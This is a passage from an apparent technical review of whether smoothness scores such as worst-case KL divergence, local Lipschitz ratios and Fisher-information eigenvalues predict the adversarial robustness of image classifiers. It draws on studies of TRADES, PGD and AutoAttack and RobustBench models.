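| Optimiser | −0.65 ± 0.48 | −0.26 ± 0.70 | −0.45 ± 0.01 | −0.46 ± 0.10 |
| Batch size | −0.46 ± 0.40 | −0.36 ± 0.46 | −0.45 ± 0.03 | −0.46 ± 0.08 |
| Cropping and flipping | −0.37 ± 0.60 | −0.51 ± 0.66 | −0.48 ± 0.04 | −0.43 ± 0.12 |
| Extra images | −0.45 ± 0.61 | −0.38 ± 0.69 | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.45 ± 0.02 |
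| Early stopping | −0.63 ± 0.47 | −0.45 ± 0.74 | −0.40 ± 0.20 | −0.37 ± 0.29 |

When only the number of attack steps varies, each group contains two networks, so tau within a group is either −1 or 1. An average of −0.94 means the smoother network was more robust in about 97% of groups. This is probably an easy comparison, because training on one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to attacks with more steps. Many of these groups may therefore pair a network whose defence failed with one whose defence worked.

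Among networks trained with the same number of steps, the average correlation (tau) with test robust accuracy is only −0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.36, so tau is close to zero or positive in at least one of those groups. Among networks trained with the same method, the correlation remains intact at −0.47. Much of the overall result therefore seems to depend on the difference between one-step and ten-step training, not the difference between standard and adversarial training.

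Grouping networks that differ in only one setting comes close to a controlled experiment, but each tau is then calculated from very few networks, and for several settings the standard deviation is larger than the average. Large groups give more stable values, but their networks also differ in many other settings that can affect both the score and the robustness.

Among the networks with low adversarial loss, tau between the KL score and the gap averages −0.40 when the training method stays the same and −0.03 when only the training method changes. The score thus tracks the gap among networks trained by the same method, but not between networks trained by different methods, such as TRADES and ordinary adversarial training. This may be because TRADES lowers the divergence by design, whatever else it does to the network.

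Averages of either kind can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures of generalisation under standard training on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Some did well on average, but every measure had at least one change of settings whose effect it always predicted wrongly. The paper recommends judging a measure by its worst performance across settings. The large standard deviations in the table suggest that the KL score would also do badly if judged this way.

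### Stronger predictors

Several other measures track the gap more closely than the KL score does, as the tau values in the table show. "Adversarial loss" is the average cross-entropy on attacked training images, and "adversarial margin" is the average probability of the correct class on those images minus the highest probability of any other class.

| Measure | Test robust accuracy, all networks | Gap, all networks | Gap, low adversarial loss | Gap, matched adversarial loss |
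|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case KL score | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | −0.40 | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Length of the input gradient | −0.17 | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
| Adversarial loss | −0.58 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Adversarial margin | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The adversarial margin is the best of these predictors for both targets when all networks are included. But it comes close to measuring training robust accuracy, because an attacked image has a positive margin exactly when the network still classifies it correctly. Computing the margin also requires an attack and correct labels, and anyone with both can measure robust accuracy on held-out images directly. The main practical advantage of the KL score is that it needs no labels, though it still needs an attack.

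When adversarial loss is matched, the length of the input gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the image, still has the strongest correlation with the gap. The correlation is again negative, so networks with steeper losses had smaller gaps. However, gradient length correlates only weakly with test robust accuracy, with a tau of −0.17.

Kim, Park and colleagues also predicted the gap among networks with low adversarial loss by combining that loss with one other measure at a time. R² was 0.87 with the KL score, 0.87 with the number of parameters, and 0.91 with the input gradient. The KL score adds little information about the gap once the adversarial loss is known.

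### The check on published networks

Kim, Park and colleagues also analysed more than 100 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, to see whether the findings extend beyond their own networks. These included transformers, which are a different family of architectures, and networks trained partly on images from generative models. Loss and margin, on both clean and attacked images, and the length of the input gradient tracked the gap consistently across the three datasets. Kim, Park and colleagues do not name the KL score or the local Lipschitz ratio among the consistent measures.

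This check compared the measures with the gap, so it doesn't show whether the smoother networks on the leaderboard have higher test robust accuracy. It also lacked details of how developers had trained the networks, including whether they used early stopping, so most of the groupings were impossible. The networks could still be grouped by architecture. For path norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights, tau with the gap on CIFAR-100 was 0.09 across all networks but averaged 0.55 among networks with the same architecture.

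### The same attack for the score and the verdict

This study uses PGD to measure both the KL score and robust accuracy, so the two can correlate merely because PGD fails. Suppose two networks both have a true robust accuracy of 20%, but one has gradient masking, which means that following its gradients no longer leads to damaging perturbations that still exist. PGD might give a KL score of 0.1 and a robust accuracy of 50% for that network, and 0.8 and 20% for the other. The pair would then count as evidence that smoother networks are more robust, although both are equally easy to fool. Measuring the score on training images and the accuracy on test images does not prevent this, because gradient masking would normally affect both sets.

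AutoAttack would give a more independent test, but it is slow. Kim, Park and colleagues needed ten minutes per batch of images on WRN-34-10, and estimated that attacking all their networks would take at least a year on six graphics processors. They used it on only 30 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The gaps measured with AutoAttack had an almost linear relationship to those measured with PGD, with two exceptions.

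This suggests that PGD is a reasonable substitute for AutoAttack on most published networks. The evidence is weaker for the study's 1,344 networks, because RobustBench already tests its entries with AutoAttack, which discourages submissions that only resist weaker attacks. The study trained 576 of its networks on one-step attacks, and nobody has reported how those perform under AutoAttack. The two attacks can give very different results for an individual network. One network in *PRBench* withstood PGD on a third of images but AutoAttack on none. Papers still commonly measure the gap with PGD. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses AutoAttack in some of its tests of robust accuracy, but reports the gap with ten steps of PGD unless it states otherwise.

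### Correlation, causation and later work

The study compares networks that were already trained, so it cannot show that making a network smoother would make it more robust. A setting such as the number of attack steps may change both properties without either causing the other. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example with linear classifiers. A bound on the error rate based on the length of the weight vector may match the data well, yet multiplying the weights by a positive constant changes the length without changing any predictions. The KL score has a similar weakness, since changing the temperature can alter it greatly while robust accuracy stays the same.

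Correlations like these can also depend on training details that the study did not vary. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and corrupted a growing share of its labels. Reducing the learning rate of the Adam optimiser tenfold reversed the trend in path norm. Kim, Park and colleagues had found path norm to be one of the better predictors of the gap, with a tau of 0.63 among networks with low adversarial loss. They trained every network with stochastic gradient descent and the same schedule of learning-rate cuts, so it is unclear whether the KL correlations would hold under a similar change.

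No replication or direct critique of the KL results appears to have been published from 2024 to 2026. The closest follow-up, *Complexity Matters* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2024), used the software released with the study to examine the same three types of network. It tested effective dimensionality instead of the KL score. This measure uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how many directions in the space of weights the data have determined. Networks with lower effective dimensionality kept a larger share of their accuracy under attack, and linear fits reached an R² of at least 0.73. These fits excluded outliers and used accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, so their R² values are not comparable with the 0.13 for the KL score.

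In their benchmark, Nakai and colleagues applied the same kind of rank correlation to corrupted images instead of adversarial ones. They found that measures that were useful on clean test images were not reliably useful on corrupted ones, and that the best measures depended on the architecture.

A small experiment in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) bears on the difficulty of ranking networks that are already fairly robust. Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and recorded every step of a PGD attack on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The recordings included the average loss at each step and how steadily the gradient kept its direction between steps, an indicator of how smooth the loss is along the attack's path. Both measures were similar in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the label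 changed separated the networks better. This is slight evidence because the experiment covered only one architecture and two adversarial training budgets, and it concerns the loss rather than the KL divergence. Still, it fits the low R² values that Kim, Park and colleagues found among networks with low adversarial loss.

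## Other comparisons between models and architectures

Several smaller studies have compared smoothness with resistance to attack, using different scores, attacks and networks from the study of 1,344 models. Most find that defended networks are smoother than undefended ones. Their results are less clear on whether smoothness can rank networks that all have some defence. Ranking defended networks matters more in practice than separating them from undefended ones, because a few steps of PGD are enough to show that an undefended network is not robust.

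### An inverse KL score

In 2019, Yu and colleagues proposed a metric, the reciprocal of the worst-case KL divergence, that is higher for smoother models. On CIFAR-10 they tested three architectures, each trained in three ways: with no defence, gradient regularisation (a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the image), and adversarial training. They then attacked the networks with 30 steps of PGD and 30 steps of the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which is designed to raise a wrong class's logit above the correct class's. Both attacks were limited to an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255.

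| Network | Training | Inverse KL score | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | No defence | 58.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet | No defence | 59.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | No defence | 67.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Gradient regularisation | 77.8 | 18.7% | 17.5% |
| DenseNet | Gradient regularisation | 77.9 | 18.6% | 17.2% |
| ConvNet | Gradient regularisation | 86.5 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
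| DenseNet | Adversarial training | 142.4 | 39.1% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 162.7 | 44.3% | 43.1% |
| ConvNet | Adversarial training | 182.6 | 39.6% | 38.7% |

The score separates the three kinds of training perfectly. In all 27 pairs of networks with different training, the one with the higher score was also more accurate under both attacks. But in five of the six pairs in which both networks had the same defence, the higher-scoring network was less accurate under C&W, though in one case by only 0.1 percentage points. With either defence, ConvNet had the highest score and the lowest C&W accuracy.

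The score matched robustness more closely on MNIST. Yu and colleagues trained six networks, using two architectures, each with no defence, a weaker form of adversarial training, and the PGD form. Of the 15 pairs of networks, 14 had the same order by score as by C&W accuracy, and the exception involved two networks that were almost completely vulnerable. Accuracy under C&W ranged from 0.2% to 90.3%, so most pairs were easy to order. From these results, Yu and colleagues proposed grading MNIST networks as vulnerable below a score of 100, fairly robust up to 270, and robust above that, but they did not propose grades for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

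The normalised score computes the KL divergence without softmax. It divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, adds 1 to each, and divides the results by their sum, which removes the effect of temperature. Dividing the weights and biases of an undefended ConvNet's last layer by 100 raised a softmax version of the score from 0.96 to about 1,678, although the network's decisions stayed the same. The normalised score only moved from 58.3 to 57.9.

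The normalisation makes predictions much flatter. If one logit is 10 and nine are 0, softmax gives the top class a probability of 99.96%, but this method gives it 18%. The resulting divergences are therefore not comparable with ordinary KL scores. Adding the same constant to every logit also changes the normalised probabilities, although it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Logits of 10 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, while logits of 100 and 90 become 0.51 and 0.49. A network with a large constant in all its logits would therefore look smoother even though its softmax predictions were the same.

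Small differences in the score may not mean much. The undefended ResNet-18 scored 67.9 in the main comparison but 110.9 in the rescaling experiment, and the second score is higher than that of any network with gradient regularisation.

The score was more useful for exposing two defences that only appeared to work: defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened predictions of another, and gradient inhibition. On CIFAR-10, the distilled network was 72.3% accurate under PGD but 0.0% accurate under C&W, and its score of 60.5 was close to the undefended network's 58.3. The network with gradient inhibition was 79.7% accurate under PGD but 0.1% accurate under C&W, and its score was 70.0. Yu and colleagues explain that both defences make the gradient vanish in the softmax and the logarithm of the loss, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Their own search probably succeeded because it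 bypasses softmax, as C&W does. A KL search on ordinary softmax probabilities would not have this advantage.

### Local Lipschitz ratios and the distance between classes

Yang and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect smooth classifiers to be robust. If no logit changes by more than L per unit of distance, the gap between the top two logits closes by at most 2L per unit. The label is therefore safe up to a distance of

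(logit gap) / 2L.

A low L is not enough by itself, since a network with small logit gaps can be smooth and still easy to fool.

They then asked whether image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both smooth and accurate. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, almost seven times the 0.031 that attacks are usually allowed to change each value. On SVHN, the smallest difference is 0.094 once three duplicate or very noisy images are removed. When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust up to a distance of r. It computes the distance from the input to each class, divides by r, and chooses the nearest class. These outputs change by at most 1/r per unit of distance. Building this classifier requires knowing every image in each class, so the construction proves that such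 a classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to train one.

Of the training methods that Yang and colleagues compared, adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training (which also uses unlabelled images) produced the smoothest and most robust networks. All three left large gaps between training and test accuracy, on both clean and attacked images. Adding dropout to TRADES and robust self-training narrowed these gaps and improved test accuracy, robust accuracy and smoothness on test images. Smoothness and robustness improved together, but both improvements could be due to dropout reducing overfitting.

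Croce and colleagues checked the result on the networks collected by RobustBench, which come from many research groups. They used a slightly different ratio from Yang and colleagues, who measured the change between the clean image and a perturbed one. Croce and colleagues let both points move within a perturbation budget of 8/255 and searched for the steepest change between them, running 50 search steps on each of 256 images.

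Croce and colleagues first compared networks that share the WRN-28-10 architecture, measuring smoothness at the output and after each group of layers. The standard network was the least smooth everywhere, but the ranking of the others depended on where smoothness was measured. Two of the most robust networks had the smoothest outputs, yet in the middle layers they were the least smooth after the standard one. Croce and colleagues suggest that this is because these two networks use Swish instead of ReLU as their activation function.

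An "angular" version of the ratio divides each output vector by its l2 length and so ignores overall scale. By this measure, all the robust WRN-28-10 networks were within the same order of magnitude at every layer. Part of the difference in the raw ratio therefore came from scale, though the networks could still be ranked within that narrower range. Their robust accuracies were also close together. The leaderboard lists robust WRN-28-10 models with downloadable weights at between 54.9% and 62.8% under AutoAttack, and the standard model at 0%.

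Croce and colleagues plotted the ratio against robust accuracy for a larger set of robust networks with different architectures and described a clear relationship. They give no correlation coefficient, so their result is hard to compare with the tau of −0.40 that Kim, Park and colleagues found for the local Lipschitz ratio.

RobustBench also provides evidence that robust networks tend to be underconfident, which lowers a raw KL score. Croce and colleagues measured each model's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The error was 4% for the standard network and 21% on average for networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks. Lowering the temperature below 1, which raises confidence, improved calibration for most of these networks. The only overconfident models were the standard network and one trained to maximise its margins.

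The most extreme network had a calibration error of 70% and a clean accuracy of about 85%, so its average confidence must have been around 15%. If a ten-class prediction gives 15% to the top class and spreads the rest evenly, a divergence of just 0.006 nats can change its label. The network's raw KL score could easily have been among the lowest, even though its robust accuracy of 53.7% was in the middle of the leaderboard. The gap in raw KL scores between standard and robust networks therefore probably overstates the difference in how stable their decisions are.

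### Wider networks

Researchers often use wide networks for adversarial training because these networks tend to reach higher robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that wider networks nevertheless have lower perturbation stability, the share of images that keep their predicted label under attack. They trained versions of WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, multiplying the basic width by 1, 5 or 10 and trying six weights for the KL penalty. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The last column of the table is perturbation stability minus robust accuracy, which is the share of images that keep a wrong label.

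| Width | Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 13.1% |
| 1 | 18 | 70.1% | 74.6% | 47.0% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 18 | 80.0% | 73.8% | 55.4% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 15.6% |

At either weight, the narrowest network is the most stable and the least robust. Its extra stability comes from wrong predictions that stay the same under attack. With a weight of 6, it keeps a wrong label on 21.5% of images, compared with 13.1% for the widest network. These percentages may be too high if the attack always pushed predictions away from the true label, since such an attack isn't designed to change a prediction that is already wrong.

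Stability predicts robust accuracy poorly across the whole experiment. The 18 combinations of width and penalty weight form 153 pairs, and the more stable network had lower robust accuracy in 91 of them (tau = −0.19). The relationship depends on width. Among the widest networks, the more stable one was also more robust in 13 of 15 pairs, compared with only 2 of 15 among the narrowest. Raising the penalty weight made every network more stable and usually less accurate on clean images. For the narrow networks, the loss of accuracy soon outweighed the gain in stability.

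The best penalty weight was therefore 9 for the narrowest networks, 12 for the middle width and 18 for the widest. Wu and colleagues note that researchers commonly tuned the weight on small networks and reused it on large ones, which made the large ones less robust than they could have been. They developed a method that adjusts the weight automatically during training. A network of width 10 trained this way reached 54.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model of the same size, so the benefit also holds under a stronger attack than PGD.

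To explain the drop in stability, Wu and colleagues derived an upper limit on how steeply the loss can change with the input. For a fully connected network whose weights stay close to their random starting values, the limit grows with the square root of width times depth, so making the network ten times as wide raises it by a factor of about 3.2. Because a higher limit doesn't prove that the loss is actually steeper, they also recorded the largest input gradient over ten attack steps during the training of real networks. It was generally larger in wider networks.

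### Capacity in the last layers

The effect of size also depends on which part of the network is enlarged. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, and tested them with 20-step PGD.

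The standard design ranked 45th in robustness. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its successive stages and used half as many parameters as the standard design. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points depending on how the blocks were distributed. Removing the last stage entirely left robust accuracy about 2 points below the standard design's.

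Reducing the width of the last stage had a similar effect. A network with width factors of 10, 10 and 4 had a robust accuracy of 54.99%, compared with about 52% for the standard 10, 10 and 10. To find out why, Huang and colleagues measured perturbation stability and an empirical Lipschitz ratio on the test images. They computed the ratio only at the perturbation that PGD found, so it can miss steeper changes at other perturbations within the budget. As they shrank the last stage, the ratio fell, while stability and robust accuracy rose.

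Two other results from the same study fit less well. Narrowing the middle stage also lowered the whole network's ratio, but improved neither stability nor robust accuracy. When Huang and colleagues cut the 10-10-4 design to a quarter of its width, it became much smoother and more stable, but its clean accuracy fell from 87.00% to 80.61% and its robust accuracy from 54.99% to 50.90%. Doubling the width instead raised robust accuracy slightly, to 55.35%. The small network is another case where a smoother model is less robust because it is less accurate to begin with.

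The redesign still helped under AutoAttack, but less than under PGD. With ordinary adversarial training, the doubled 10-10-4 network reached 50.03% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.18% for a conventional network of similar size, whereas the difference under PGD was more than 2 points. With TRADES, the AutoAttack gain was 1.6 points.

Huang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with random Gaussian weights. The bound grows exponentially with depth. Based on this bound, a smaller first stage should also make the whole network smoother. In their experiments, narrowing the first stage made that stage smoother but not the whole network. They attribute this to interactions between distant layers that their proof does not include.

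### A different "perturbation stability"

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, use the term "perturbation stability" for a different quantity. They estimate to first order how much the output changes when the input moves to a random point within an l2 budget, then average the size of that change over inputs, perturbations and weights. A larger value means a less robust network, whereas a larger value of Wu and colleagues' measure means a more stable one.

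Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on this average for networks whose weights hardly change during training. As width increases, the bound rises, then falls, then levels off. The effect of depth depends on the variance of the random initial weights. Under LeCun initialisation, each additional layer multiplies the bound by about 0.71, so ten more layers reduce it to about a thirtieth. Under He initialisation, which doubles the variance, the bound grows with depth, but only polynomially.

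These results seem to contradict the finding that wide networks are less stable, but Zhu and colleagues study average changes, which they argue a Lipschitz constant cannot describe because it measures the worst case. Robust accuracy also depends on the worst case, so their limits are weak evidence about it. The limits also apply only to networks close to their random starting point or, in a separate analysis, to two-layer networks early in training.

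### Fisher-information scores on four networks

In June 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed two smoothness scores based on the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. This eigenvalue determines the largest KL divergence that very small perturbations can cause. The norm score is the average eigenvalue over a set of images, so lower means smoother. The reciprocal score is the average of one divided by the eigenvalue, so higher means smoother. The table compares both scores with attack success rates for four networks on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which an attack changes the predicted label.

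| Network | Norm score | Reciprocal score | C&W success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The norm score orders five of the six pairs of networks the same way as C&W success and four the same way as PGD success. The reciprocal score matches C&W on all six pairs and PGD on five. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the reciprocal score can replace the C&W attack to some extent, but four networks provide only weak evidence. A random ordering would match C&W at least as well as the norm score does in 4 cases out of 24, and PGD at least as well in 9 out of 24. A perfect match has a 1 in 24 chance, but comparing two scores with two attacks makes it more likely that at least one comparison will match perfectly.

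The attack success rates also seem to come from few images. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe samples of 500, but the rates for VGG16 are exactly what 12 and 47 successes on 84 images would give, and those for ResNet18 match 17 and 66 successes on 74. The rates for the other two networks fit totals of 77 and 66 images. These totals suggest that they attacked about 100 images per network and counted only the correctly classified ones. If so, the difference in PGD success between DenseNet121 and ViT-B-16 is one or two images. The difference between ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 under C&W is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

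All four networks appear to have been adversarially trained on C&W examples, since an appendix reports the same norm scores for networks trained that way. The training gave them little protection against PGD, which still succeeded on 89% to 97% of images for three of them. The comparison therefore does not show whether the scores can rank networks with strong defences.

Zhang, Li and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks were trained against a different attack. But a robust network should also resist attacks it wasn't trained on. PGD is a more informative test than C&W because it succeeded much more often on every network. The C&W attack ran for only 20 steps, so resisting it is weaker evidence of robustness.

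They also enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can have an l2 length of up to about 12.2, seven times as much as on the original images. If the worst perturbation had this length and followed the leading eigenvector, the quadratic formula would give ResNet18 a divergence of about 57 nats. The formula is a poor approximation for divergences that large, so these scores measure the effect of much smaller changes than the attacks make.

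#### What produces a score of 97,685

VGG16's reciprocal score is almost 800 times that of ResNet18, the next highest. If every image had the average eigenvalue of 0.09, the score would be about 11. A single image with an eigenvalue of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ could produce the average of 97,685 over 500 images, even if the other 499 contributed nothing.

Saturated (very confident) predictions produce such tiny eigenvalues. For a linear two-class classifier with weights of length 4, a logit gap of about 20 is enough. A few saturated predictions can therefore dominate the reciprocal score, even though the network may be easy to fool on the other images.

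The reciprocal score is also unstable between experiments. In a separate comparison of the same architectures on CIFAR-10, VGG16 scores 1.04, the lowest of the four, and ResNet18 scores 9.61. Differences in training may explain part of the discrepancy. But two results for ResNet18 after C&W training also differ, at 124.61 and 186.46, while the corresponding norm scores differ less, at 0.77 and 0.82.

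The norm score clearly tracked robustness to C&W attacks in at least one case. For ResNet18, C&W training reduced the score from 2.38 to 0.82 and the success rate of C&W attacks from 93.64% to 29.60%. The success rate of PGD attacks fell much less than the score did, by only about an eighth, to 86.67%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also used upper limits on the architectures' sensitivity to predict their order from least to most robust: DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. But in the experiments, VGG16 had the best norm score, and both attacks succeeded least often against it. The researchers call the predicted trend largely consistent with the experiments and attribute the differences to trained weights, the data and estimation errors.

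#### Comparing datasets

The scores are harder to interpret across datasets. The next table shows ResNet18 on three of them. The medical data are chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Norm score | Reciprocal score | C&W success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5.95 | 36.28 | 37.08% | 98.88% |
| ImageNet | 1.11 | 1.44 | 95.24% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 5.69 | 62.07% | 94.83% |

By the norm score, the network is more than five times as smooth on ImageNet as on the medical images, but both attacks succeeded more often on ImageNet. The medical images have both the worst norm score and the best reciprocal score. This is possible only if the eigenvalues vary greatly between images, so that a few sensitive images largely determine the norm score and a few saturated images largely determine the reciprocal score.

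The reciprocal score again matches the C&W order, but PGD succeeded on at least 94% of images in all three datasets, so its success rates barely distinguish them. The ImageNet rates are also consistent with a sample of only 21 correctly classified images. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the eigenvalue depends on the input data, which makes it difficult to rank models across datasets. The number of classes and the typical confidence also differ between datasets, and both affect the Fisher information matrix.

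### Attention and convolution

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared ViT-B-16 and ResNet18 on three datasets. ViT-B-16 is a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from all parts of an image, while ResNet18 uses convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels.

| Dataset | Norm score, ViT / ResNet | C&W success, ViT / ResNet | PGD success, ViT / ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 39.39% / 22.97% | 96.97% / 89.19% |
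| CIFAR-100 | 0.55 / 0.73 | 65.22% / 62.07% | 93.48% / 94.83% |
| Medical | 2.11 / 5.95 | 20.25% / 37.08% | 98.73% / 98.88% |

The transformer has the lower norm score on every dataset, but it is clearly harder to fool only under C&W on the medical images. On CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded more often against the transformer. The differences on CIFAR-100 are too small to interpret with samples of this size. These results don't support a general claim that attention makes networks more robust by making them smoother. The two networks also differ greatly in size, so even a consistent difference would have several possible causes.

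### Text and language models

All these comparisons use images, where a pixel value can change by an arbitrarily small amount. The smallest possible edit to text replaces, adds or removes a character, so a perturbation budget for text usually limits the number of edits or allows only changes that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms and minor misspellings.

Another option is to perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens (pieces of text). An embedding can change by a small l2 distance, so gradient searches and the Fisher formula still apply. But the perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any real token, so someone who can only type text couldn't produce it.

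An image classifier outputs one distribution over a few classes, while a language model outputs a distribution over thousands of possible next tokens at every position in its reply. Anyone computing a KL score for a language model therefore has to specify which positions it covers and how to combine them. The divergence can also be large when the meaning stays the same. If the probabilities of starting a reply with "Certainly" and "Sure" change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the divergence is 1.76 nats, but the rest of the reply may be equivalent. If the probabilities of refusing and accepting a harmful request change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but the model is now more likely to accept than refuse.

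It would therefore be premature to apply the image results to language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* presumes a link between stable and harmless output, which is a separate hypothesis. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They expect their Fisher scores to take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters, and note that generative models would need a new formulation of the Fisher matrix.

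## Whether training for a low divergence produces robust models

Training experiments can test whether smoothness causes robustness more directly than comparisons of finished networks do, because researchers can add a penalty on the KL divergence and see whether robust accuracy rises. The best-known such penalty is in TRADES, a training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two parts.

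### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier's robust error is the share of images it gets wrong under attack, or one minus its robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues split it into the natural error, which is the share of images it misclassifies without any perturbation, and the boundary error, which is the share it classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies under some allowed perturbation.

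Reducing either the natural error or the boundary error can increase the other. In an example by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes at intervals of length ε, the perturbation budget. The most accurate classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into the next interval, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is half as large. Image classes are not interleaved like this. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in CIFAR-10 lie much further apart than the usual budget, so the example doesn't show that the trade-off is inevitable there.

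Neither error has a useful gradient, because both count labels. Zhang, Xing and colleagues therefore replaced each error with a smooth function that is always at least as large. For two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the label. If a perturbed input x′ gets a different label, the product f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative. Suppose a function of this product is never negative, and is at least 1 whenever the product is zero or negative. Its average is then at least as large as the boundary error. Minimising that average pushes the boundary error down without using the correct label.

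### The loss and the inner search

With more than two classes, TRADES minimises

cross-entropy(true label, clean prediction) + β × max divergence(clean prediction, perturbed prediction),

where the maximum is over all perturbations within the budget and β is the weight on smoothness. (Zhang, Xing and colleagues write β as 1/λ.) Each training step has three stages:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every image in the batch, as a random start for the search.
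2. Take several PGD steps that increase the divergence from the clean prediction. On CIFAR-10 there were ten steps of 0.007, within an l-infinity budget of 0.031.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and update the weights to reduce the sum of the two terms.

The original paper uses cross-entropy for the second term as well, but later descriptions, including *Bridged adversarial training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), use KL divergence. The cross-entropy between two predictions equals their KL divergence plus the entropy of the first, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. The entropy of the clean prediction doesn't depend on the perturbation, so the search is the same with either choice.

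Cross-entropy and KL divergence lead to different weight updates. With two classes, the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.693, whenever the predicted label changes. The KL divergence can be close to zero even then, if the clean prediction is uncertain. TRADES therefore also needs its first term, which makes correct predictions more confident, so that changing them requires a larger divergence.

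### Raising the weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The last column of the table is the boundary error, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
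| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

This is good evidence that the penalty itself produces robustness, since only its weight changed. However, the benefit shrinks quickly as the weight increases. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

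Zhang, Xing and colleagues did not report KL scores for these networks, so the table shows the effect of the weight, not of a measured divergence. In Wu and colleagues' width experiments, a higher weight made every network's labels more stable, but the narrowest network eventually lost robust accuracy.

### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

For their main result, Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with TRADES, using a weight of 6 on the divergence term. Its accuracy was 84.92% on clean images, 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000 steps. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 47.04% accurate under the 20-step attack. A TRADES entry also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels.

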